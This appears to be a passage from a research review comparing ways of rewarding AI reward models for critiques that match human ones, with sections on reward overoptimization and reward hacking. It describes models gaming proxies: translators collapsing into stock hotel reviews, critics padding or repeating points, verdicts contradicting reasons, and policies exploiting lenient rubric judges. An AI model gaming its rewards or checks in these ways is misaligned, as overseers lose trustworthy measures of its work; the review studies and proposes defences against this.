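The training algorithm also scales the rewards differently. Both original methods divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Li and colleagues did not. If all eight verdicts in a group are right, four critiques match, and a match adds 0.5, the advantages are ±1 with the division and ±0.25 without it. A group with four right and four wrong verdicts and no matches has advantages of ±0.5 without the division, so the verdict counts for more relative to the critique than it did in the original methods. This change may have weakened the signal that the older methods rely on.

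The base models differed too. RM-NLHF started from a model built for long reasoning that judged responses poorly, so it had a lot of room to improve. Li and colleagues turned off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode and trained only small add-on modules called LoRA adapters, leaving the rest of each network fixed. Their general prompt asks for a concise analysis, whereas the rationale-consistency reward depends on an ordered list of reasons. A weaker matcher would also have hurt the older methods.

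The choice of tests can't explain everything. The Qwen-Character team had used six of the seven tests. The set leaves out JudgeBench, where rationale consistency did best, but includes RM-Bench, where the retrained versions scored 0.2 and 1.4 points below the outcome reward.

Finally, Li and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method. Researchers tend to spend more effort on getting their own system to work, and settings that suit it may not suit the others. The same caution applies to the original papers, where each team built both its method and the baseline. The evidence suggests that a process reward can add about two points of accuracy in a setup tuned for it, but nobody has yet shown that the gain persists when the setup changes.

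Training models to copy human critiques did worse than every form of reinforcement learning, and for Qwen3-4B it did worse than no training. HelpSteer3's one- or two-sentence justifications seem more useful as a reference for scoring critiques than as examples to imitate.

### Improvement on the trained measure

All four teams also report that their models' critiques agree better with the references. Because training rewarded this agreement, the improvement confirms that the models learned the task but gives little evidence that the critiques are better.

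The figures are more informative when the test material differs from the training material. Wang and colleagues measured their larger model's rationale consistency, the average share of human points it recovered, on HelpSteer3 and on CW-Atomic, a creative-writing set annotated by different people.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
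| Outcome and agreement | 0.372 | 0.253 |

On familiar data from HelpSteer3, the score rose by almost half. On creative writing it rose by only 0.014, which could easily be chance with 207 examples. Training with the outcome reward, which uses verdicts alone, lowered the creative writing score by 0.071, so outside its training data the agreement reward mostly kept the critiques from getting worse. DeepSeek-R1 matched the critiques in this test and a different model matched them in training, so the improvement on HelpSteer3 isn't limited to the matcher used in training.

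Lai and colleagues found the same deterioration. Before training, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with a critique that did not match the reference. Outcome-only training raised this share to 46.9% even as accuracy improved, and R-Align lowered it to 29.2%.

Comparing the critiques' vocabulary is a cruder check, but it doesn't need a matcher. The Qwen-Character team counted 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in RM-NLHF's critiques, compared with 1,633 in the outcome-only model's. RM-NLHF used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, while the outcome-only model used "comprehensive" and "clear" more often. RM-NLHF's critiques are evidently less formulaic, although a varied critique can still be wrong.

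### Models trained with the reward model

A more informative test is to train another model with the reward model and measure how well that model performs. All four teams found that rewarding agreement with humans helped on this test.

The Qwen-Character team trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with RM-NLHF and another with the outcome-only reward model, using 100 steps of GRPO for each. Four language models compared the two copies' answers on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests. The RM-NLHF copy won 52.3% of the comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its lead varied from about 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge to under 6 with Qwen3-Max or Kimi K2.5. The RM-NLHF copy also gave shorter answers, so the common bias of judges toward longer answers cannot explain its lead.

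On the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that the agreement reward raised the creative writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. The score on hard prompts rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, but the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers suggest that creative requests contain hidden requirements, such as a word limit or a compulsory element, and that the outcome-only reward model can fail to detect when a response misses them.

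In R-Align, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with six reward models and averaged its scores on eight tests.

| Reward model | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

R-Align's 8-billion-parameter reward model was hardly more accurate than the one trained only on outcomes, but training with it produced a better model. Outcome-only training had made the other reward model more accurate than untrained Qwen3, but no more useful. Both results support the argument that reaching the right verdict for bad reasons does harm later.

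With the larger reward model, the advantage over outcome-only training averaged 4.3 points on the three conversational tests, which language models grade, but only 1.2 points on the five tests of mathematics, science, code and exact instructions, which have checkable answers. The smaller figure is probably the safer estimate, because language-model graders may favor the same qualities as the language models that wrote and matched the reference critiques.

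Lai and colleagues go further and argue that matching critiques predict a reward model's usefulness much better than accuracy does. Across their reward models, the trained model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the share of HelpSteer3 cases in which both verdict and critique were right, but at only 0.37 with accuracy. This contrast depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. It was slightly more accurate than untrained Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, but 59.0% of its right verdicts had mismatched critiques, and the model trained with it collapsed. For the six reward models in the table, the correlations are 0.90 for the share with both right and 0.81 for accuracy. Checking critiques may expose an occasional disastrous reward model, but among ordinary ones it predicts usefulness only slightly better than accuracy does.

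Li and colleagues found the same pattern as in their accuracy comparison when they used each reward model to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions, the trained model scored 83.7% with the outcome-only reward model, 83.6% with rationale consistency, 84.1% with RM-NLHF and 87.1% with EnGRICH. It had scored 84.8% before this training, so only EnGRICH improved it. The two older methods, rationale consistency and RM-NLHF, were also within 0.6 points of the outcome-only reward model on the two other tests.

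### Revisions guided by the critiques

Training another model uses only the reward model's verdicts, so the Qwen-Character team tested the critiques separately. RM-NLHF chose the two best answers to each question, each reward model critiqued them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new answer based on each critique. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, 87.2% of the new answers were correct with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the outcome-only model's, a difference of eight programs. On 500 mathematics problems, the scores were 68.4% and 67.0%.

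The reward models differed more when they picked the best of eight programs with no editing. RM-NLHF's picks were correct 86.0% of the time, while the outcome-only model's were correct 75.0% of the time, below the 77.1% for a single unselected answer.

Li and colleagues ran a similar revision test with two other editing models and found the largest gains with EnGRICH. But each reward model first chose its own pair of answers to critique, so part of the gain may come from choosing better answers.

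### Rewarding critiques for the improvement they produce

If a good critique is one that leads to a better answer, developers could reward the improvement directly and do without human critiques. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues trained a critic this way for creative writing and research reports in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026). The critic comments on an answer, and a second model, the actor, uses the comments to revise it.

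A capable actor may improve its answer while ignoring the critique, so a better revision doesn't prove that the critique helped. Kim and colleagues therefore give the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revision to a judge, the open model gpt-oss-120B. The judge rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether that weakness improved, and whether the revision still fits the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAISCORE, which serves as the GRPO reward. Each group contains four critiques of the same answer, and the same actor revises the answer in response to each one.

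In a test of the critiques before any further training, the actor, Qwen3-8B, revised its answers to WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, using different kinds of feedback. Its original answers scored 72.33.

| Feedback | Score after revision |
|---|---|
| None | 73.30 |
| A TAISCORE critique of a different answer | 72.88 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 73.82 |
| Critic rewarded for how good its critiques look | 74.23 |
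| Critic rewarded for any improvement in the answer | 74.44 |
| Critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.11 |

The first two rows are controls. A second try alone accounts for about one point of the improvement, and a critique written for a different answer helps no more than having no critique, so the content of the critique matters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to write critiques also beat a model many times its size that lacked this training. TAISCORE's lead over the simpler improvement reward is only 0.67 points.

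Kim and colleagues then trained the actor to prefer its revised answers to its original ones, which raised its unaided score to 75.96. Three rounds of alternately training the critic and the actor raised it to 76.72. The critic must be retrained as the actor improves because advice that helps a weak actor may be useless to a stronger one. Critics trained to advise two smaller models also helped Qwen3-8B, but by 2.3 and 2.8 points instead of 3.6.

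People agreed with the automatic scores. On 50 prompts, they preferred the TAISCORE-trained actor 35 times and the actor trained with the large untrained critic 7 times. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions. It picked the same best critique as gpt-oss-120B for 89.5% of the prompts and ordered 77.9% of the untied pairs the same way. This rescoring tests the ranking of single critiques within a group, unlike the comparison of matchers for rationale consistency.

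A reward for improvement handles the annotator's omissions much better than a reward for agreement does. NEW POINT would earn credit if the revised summary dropped the false causal claim, even though the annotator never mentioned it. GENERIC would earn little because it gives the actor nothing to fix. But the judge still has to recognize a real weakness without a human critique to compare against.

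Kim and colleagues' critic advises on one answer and never chooses between two, so their results can't show whether the same reward would make a reward model more accurate. A reward based on revisions would also teach a critic little about preferences that don't call for a revision. For example, an annotator may prefer one answer because it is funnier, or decide that a wrong sample size matters more than a broken word limit.

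## What happened when similarity to a reference was optimized

Text-similarity metrics take much less compute to run than language-model matchers, so they would make convenient training rewards. In three experiments, researchers trained models to raise such metrics, and the results ranged from a useful improvement to complete collapse. None of these models wrote critiques, but the experiments show how a metric that tracks human ratings well can still fail once a model trains on it.

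### Why a good measure can be a bad target

Suppose a model writes 1,000 critiques, of which 50 (5%) are sound. A measure accepts 90% of the sound critiques and 15% of the unsound ones. The share of accepted critiques that are sound is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.045 / 0.1875 = 0.24

The measure classifies 85% of the critiques correctly, which would look respectable in a validation study. But the model writes 19 unsound critiques for every sound one, so 76% of the rewarded critiques are unsound.

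Such a reward can still be useful because a sound critique is six times as likely to earn it as an unsound one, so training should make sound critiques more common. But the 15% is an average, and the measure may accept some kinds of unsound critique much more often than others. Suppose 10 of the 950 unsound critiques are of a kind the measure always accepts, such as a stock sentence that resembles most human critiques. The measure then accepts about 14% of the other 940. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of critique by its acceptance rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

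| Rounds of training | Accepted by the measure | Sound | Stock sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 37% | 24% | 5% |
| 4 | 92% | 76% | 23% |
| 10 | 94% | 64% | 36% |
| 20 | 96% | 38% | 62% |
| 40 | 99% | 7% | 93% |

The reward works well for four rounds. By then the ordinary unsound critiques have almost disappeared, and the stock sentence is becoming more common relative to the sound critiques because the measure always accepts it but accepts sound critiques only nine times in ten. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. The stock sentence made up 1% of the original 1,000 critiques, so it would barely affect the results of a validation study on them. GRPO would quickly begin to reinforce it, since about 8% of groups of eight would contain one.

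*CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on rewards from a vision model, describes the same two stages. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Under strong optimization, the outcomes with the highest scores dominate. In one case, these outcomes were attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object, so its success rate fell.

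### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one.

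They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. (KL divergence measures how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart.) The gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast that gain shrinks. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

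Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score began to fall later. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original, as GRPO does, had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of lost quality. The first is random noise in the proxy. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, a response that scores two standard deviations above average on the proxy is, on average, 2r standard deviations above average in quality, where r is the correlation between proxy score and quality. With a correlation of 0.3, typical of the metrics in the code-review and explanation studies, the response is on average only 0.6 standard deviations above average in quality. Such noise makes quality rise less than the proxy score but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues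 attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, which is that optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

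The latest successor adds the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has little to offer and may do harm. The logarithm makes extra data a weak protection. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%.

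Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula fitted with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. Plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth with M is slow. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training one, so the formula still needs to be tested under reinforcement learning. It also applies only to measures learned from data, which excludes BLEU.

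### Translators trained on six metrics

Yan and colleagues gave translation metrics a direct test in 2023. They trained ordinary translation models for six language directions, then continued training each one to raise a single metric. For every source sentence, the model produced 12 candidate translations and the metric scored them. Training then lowered the expected loss

Σ P(candidate) × loss(candidate, reference)

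where a high metric score means a low loss. This raises the probability of the candidates that the metric prefers, much as GRPO does within a group.

The table shows what had happened in English-to-German translation by the time each metric peaked. UniTE is a learned metric like COMET, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

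| Metric optimized | Steps to peak | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | 550 | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE (reference only) | 400 | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

The model trained on BLEURT stopped translating. It often produced a clumsy German hotel review praising the location and helpful staff, whatever the English sentence was. The two most common versions of this review accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review a score of 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was the single letter "a". One German-to-English model trained on BARTScore repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

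Yan and colleagues traced the hotel reviews to the translation data, which contained many similar sentences, so the translator had learned to produce them easily. BLEURT happened to overrate them, and the researchers suspect that its training data had a related bias. A weakness in a metric does damage only if the model sometimes produces texts that expose it, so a metric that is safe in one setting can fail badly in another. Optimizing BLEURT cut BLEU by 97% for translation into Chinese and by 51% for translation into Finnish. For the three directions into English, BLEU fell by 7% at most and COMET rose.

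The smaller drops in BLEU under COMET and UniTE are less worrying. Yan and colleagues suggest that these translations kept the reference's meaning in different words, which BLEU would penalize.

These results are weak evidence that BERTScore is stable, because training raised it by less than 1% in every translation direction and it peaked within 300 steps. For English to German, it peaked after 100 steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT. BLEU had even less room to rise, because the researchers had used it to select the starting models. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if training raised either metric substantially.

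Combining metrics prevented the BLEURT collapse. When the reward included both BLEURT and BERTScore, the translations became as varied as the references, and COMET and UniTE scores improved. Adding COMET to BLEURT also worked. However, Yan and colleagues found the failures because scores on other metrics fell, and they point out that this check would miss a weakness shared by all the metrics.

### BLEU as a reward for chat answers

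*BLEUBERI*, a 2025 paper by Chang and colleagues, makes the best case for word overlap. They first tested BLEU, which measures this overlap, on about 900 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. Five language models wrote reference answers. Users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score against these references 74.2% of the time, and the longer answer 65.1% of the time.

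Two conventional reward models did slightly better. The one with 8 billion parameters agreed with users in 76.7% of cases and the one with 27 billion in 77.6%. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger model, but the higher figure comes from the results section, which reports the two models together.)

BLEU's agreement with users depended on the quality and length of the references. It agreed with them more than 72% of the time when given a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 60.9% of the time when the reference came from a model with half a billion parameters, which was worse than the length rule. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers, so most of their wording matched nothing in either answer.

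Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the GRPO reward for three models. They started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference, and people had written about 45% of the references in the full pool. The table gives the average score on four tests of instruction following, graded by GPT-4.1 mini.

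| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Copying the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Copying, same number of steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

(The Llama model had already had one round of training on the 50,000 references before these experiments.)

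BLEU worked almost as well as the reward model, and a random reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model only to 35.3, so the model learned something from the overlap itself. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. But training the models to copy the references for the same number of steps worked at least as well as BLEU on two of the three models, and almost as well on the third. BLEU may therefore have been mostly an indirect way to imitate good answers.

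### PrefBERT and the opposite result

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* that word overlap and BERTScore made models worse when used as rewards. (This is not the Li who led the EnGRICH work.) The paper proposed PrefBERT, a learned metric with only 150 million parameters, trained on 19,000 examples to predict a quality rating from 1 to 5 from a reference and an answer.

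The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of four rewards. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to about 3,300 test prompts, and four of the researchers rated answers to 150 of those prompts without seeing the models' names.

| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
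| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Conventional reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Copying the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the ROUGE-L and BERTScore models below the untrained one, but the human raters did not. They put the PrefBERT model only 0.15 points above the untrained one, whereas GPT-4 put it 0.39 above. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GPT-4's rating fell much further, from 3.21 to 2.62 for ROUGE-L and 2.47 for BERTScore, but people did not rate those answers. The evidence that similarity rewards do harm is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

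The conventional reward model failed most clearly. Its score rose with length, so by step 60 the model being trained was using all 1,024 tokens it was allowed. GPT-4 rated these long answers higher than those of any other 3-billion-parameter model, but people rated them well below the untrained model's answers.

### What could reconcile the two studies

Both studies trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, so the choice of algorithm can't explain why one found a large gain and the other found none.

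The starting model is a more plausible explanation. BLEUBERI began with base versions of Qwen2.5, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. One of them responded to a request for headlines with computer code mixed with Korean. Training such a model to resemble almost any competent reference would improve it. The PrefBERT experiment started from models that already followed instructions. In the BLEUBERI tests, the official instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.2, compared with 44.6 for the BLEU-trained model.

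The references probably mattered too. In the PrefBERT experiment, they came from Reddit answers, an older OpenAI model and existing documents such as Wikipedia pages. Copying them lowered the rating by a full point, whereas copying the BLEUBERI references raised scores. A reward for resembling a reference is unlikely to improve a model that gets worse by copying it. PrefBERT could improve the model despite the poor references because it was trained on quality ratings and could give a high score to an answer that didn't resemble the reference.

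Smaller experiments by Chang and colleagues support both explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts and varied one choice at a time.

| Prompts and references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lowest BLEU at the start, original references | 45.3 |
| Random prompts, original references | 40.7 |
| Highest BLEU at the start, original references | 33.4 |
| Lowest BLEU, five references per prompt | 44.2 |
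| Lowest BLEU, one Gemini 2.5 Pro reference | 34.6 |

On prompts where the model's answers already resembled the references, BLEU training slightly lowered the model's score from its untrained 34.3. The PrefBERT team did not select difficult prompts, so their model's answers may already have resembled the references on many of them. Gemini's long references also produced almost no gain, although Gemini was one of the strongest models available.

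The number of references doesn't seem to explain the difference. Training with five references worked no better than training with one, and both main experiments used one. The type of task is also a weak explanation, because BLEU nearly matched the reward model on creative writing (66.7 against 67.2), where good answers vary widely.

The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, so over-optimization is an unlikely explanation, although the PrefBERT models trained on about six times as many prompts and could have passed a peak. The researchers think the signal may have been too weak.

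### Accuracy and resistance to optimization

These experiments show that a measure can be accurate on fixed data without being resistant to optimization. Accuracy on fixed data is how well the measure ranks existing texts, and resistance to optimization is how well it continues to rank texts while a model learns to raise its score. BLEURT generally agrees with human raters better than BLEU does, but in these experiments hotel reviews received top BLEURT scores.

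Even without a collapse, Chang and colleagues found only a loose connection between BLEU's agreement with users and the quality of the trained model. Across references from five language models, the correlation was 0.34, a very imprecise figure with only five points. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a general reason to expect such gaps. Benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs, but in training it scores only the current model's outputs, which may be quite different.

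Accuracy and resistance to optimization can be related, however. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models of different sizes with equal error on held-out data were equally resistant to optimization. All their reward models had the same design and learned from the same gold model, so they probably had similar weaknesses. BLEU and BLEURT have different weaknesses, so comparing their accuracy is little help in predicting which one a model will exploit first.

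A measure can also appear resistant because training on it doesn't raise it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations. Training on BERTScore alone didn't cause a collapse, but it left BERTScore almost unchanged and slightly lowered the accuracy of both the gist and the details. Rewards from a language-model judge substantially improved both, even though BERTScore fell.

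Developers can test for resistance by repeatedly checking the measure against true quality during training, using the current model's own outputs. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did this for a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. A check before training would have missed this drop, and a check only at the end would have found it hundreds of steps late. By the end, the answers contained more citations and legal jargon. On a separate set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 that it had answered wrong.

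### What would carry over to critiques

The search for weaknesses would carry over to critiques, because it depends on the reward and not on the type of text. HelpSteer3 prescribes an opening for critiques, and its annotators often comment on correctness, so a sentence such as "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2 because it is more accurate and detailed" would overlap with a great many human critiques. It could become the equivalent of the hotel review, and it gives as little information about the responses as GENERIC does. Counting how often a model repeats the same critique would be an easy way to detect this.

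An outcome reward gives some protection that the translators lacked, because the model can't ignore the responses altogether. But the model could still choose the right response and attach a stock critique. When every verdict in a group is right, only the process reward distinguishes the outputs.

BLEUBERI's success probably wouldn't carry over to critiques. A chat answer that shares many words with a good reference usually shares its facts and format. In one of the paper's examples, the better answer matched the reference on the world's population in 2000 and on the two languages the user had asked for. But a reversed critique can share nearly all of the reference's words, as REVERSAL does. Critiques are also much shorter than chat answers, so a few matching phrases have a large effect on BLEU.

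The closest experiment to critiques is *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to write reviews of scientific papers, partly by rewarding similarity to human reviews. Su and colleagues reject BLEU as too superficial and instead use rerankers, networks that score how well two texts match and are usually used to sort search results. Other parts of the reward check the format and whether the cited papers appeared in the model's own searches. They report deeper reasoning and more accurate citations, but the similarity reward may not be responsible for these gains, because the model was trained on several rewards at once. Rerankers may also have exploitable weaknesses. Language-model matchers have them too, although models exploit them in different ways.

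Whether rewarding similarity helps at all may depend on how good the reward model's critiques already are. A current model can often write more thorough critiques than HelpSteer3's short justifications, and copying human critiques made Qwen3-4B, one of the two base models in EnGRICH, less accurate. If the PrefBERT result is a guide, rewarding similar wording would be a poor choice for Qwen3-4B.

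## How models exploit point-by-point matching, and the defences

Point-by-point matching can overrate a critique in two ways. The scoring formula may reward the wrong thing even when every match is correct, for example by not penalizing padding. Or the matcher, a language model with its own biases, may accept matches that a careful reader would reject. Having a person redo the matching helps tell these errors apart, because if the critique still scores too high, the problem is in the formula. Both errors can affect training that rewards critiques for matching human ones.

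### Longer and longer lists

Wang and colleagues of the Qwen-Character team first rewarded recall. The reward model learned to write too many points. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark scores fell. This problem had not shown up in the team's test on 49 hand-labelled critiques, where recall gave the best single result.

Models can exploit recall because an extra point can raise it but never lower it. Suppose a critique's two points match two of the three human points, and the model adds ten guesses that each have a 5% chance of matching the third. At least one guess will match with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so expected recall rises from 0.67 to 0.80. The team switched to F1, which also falls when the model adds unmatched points. The same ten guesses lower F1 from 0.80 to about 0.32.

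Average precision, the training reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, still encourages guessing, but less strongly. If the two matches come first, a successful guess adds 0.33 to the score in third place and 0.08 in twelfth, and unsuccessful guesses at the end do not lower it. A model can therefore gain by putting its best points first and then guessing.

The guesses have to sound specific because the matcher is instructed to give vague reasons a zero. After training, 98.7% of the model's reasons cited concrete evidence, but this figure does not show whether the reasons were true. The researchers also tracked seven flaws, such as one-sided praise and claims that nobody could check, but false statements about the responses were not among them.

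### Repeating the same point

F1 failed later in training. In the Qwen-Character team's longer experiments with F1 and MetaRM, the auxiliary model that predicts rewards for pairs without a human critique, the reward model learned to repeat the same criticism. Its outputs became very long, process reward rose implausibly and outcome reward fell.

F1 as defined shouldn't reward this. Suppose the human made three points and the machine makes one of them three times.

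| How the matcher counts | Matches | Machine points | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It merges the copies | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| It counts the copies separately and matches one | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| It matches each copy to a different human point | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

Only the last row exceeds the team's threshold of 0.5, and reaching that score requires a mistake. The matcher may have made it, or MetaRM may have overrated repetitive critiques, since it predicts a score without counting points. The team doesn't say which one the reward model exploited, but in either case the weakness was in a scoring model, not F1.

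Total reward can rise while accuracy falls because of how the rewards combine. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, plus 0.5 if its critique matches. A model that gets 80% of verdicts right, with matching critiques for half of those, earns 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.00 on average. If repetition makes every critique count as a match but accuracy drops to 72%, the average rises to 0.72 × 1.5 = 1.08.

The team responded with the rule that a repetitive critique scores zero, which the matcher applies before it compares any points.

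### Verdicts that contradict the reasons

When Wang and colleagues trained with the rationale reward alone, their model gave verdicts that didn't follow from its own reasons. Average precision depends only on the list of reasons, but GRPO reinforces the whole output, including any wrong verdict that follows a good list.

A perfect matcher would not have prevented this, because the reward formula did not include the verdict. The researchers multiplied the rationale reward by the outcome reward, so a wrong verdict gets no reward. This also discourages contradictions, because annotators' reasons normally support their own preference label, and a critique that matches both will rarely contradict itself.

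### What a lenient judge lets through

Reinforcement learning on rubrics, or lists of criteria, provides more evidence about matcher errors because it closely resembles scoring a critique against a list of human points. A language model judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Judges can reward nearly empty responses even when they are given a reference answer.

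Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same responses against the same criteria. The researchers then counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check but that all three panel members rejected.

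| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, a judge assessed five out of six criteria correctly, but by the end most of the new credits it gave were wrong. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last check. Policy models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge to about the same extent.

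GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and the researchers sorted these into three groups. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents for the drug-study summaries.

| Judge's error | Share | Equivalent in critique matching |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The human says that B gets the sample size and the dose wrong; the machine mentions only the dose |
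| Infers something the response never states | 34.6% | "A's figures are reliable" counts as saying that B's are wrong |
| Accepts a related claim or the right topic | 29.4% | "B misreports the study" counts as "B gets the sample size wrong" |

Splitting a human critique into single judgements should reduce the first error but does not address the other two. The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same. A stronger matcher would therefore probably make fewer mistakes of the same types, so a critic could still earn some reward for vague remarks on the right topic.

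Two of these judges, or closely related models, have also served as matchers. R-Align was trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge here, and the training matcher for rationale consistency was a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a model of that name as a possible judge. It agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of medical criteria and 67.5% of science criteria, and when it disagreed, it was nearly always too generous. It may do much better as a matcher, because comparing two short lists is easier than grading a long answer and the matcher is instructed to prefer low scores. But the result is a good reason to check it on single critiques.

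### Which shortcuts a model finds first

In ordinary training it is hard to say which bias a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the biases themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score came from an ordinary judge, and the bonus was 1 if the response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers counted hacking as starting at the step where the gap between total and clean reward had widened and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs.

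| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
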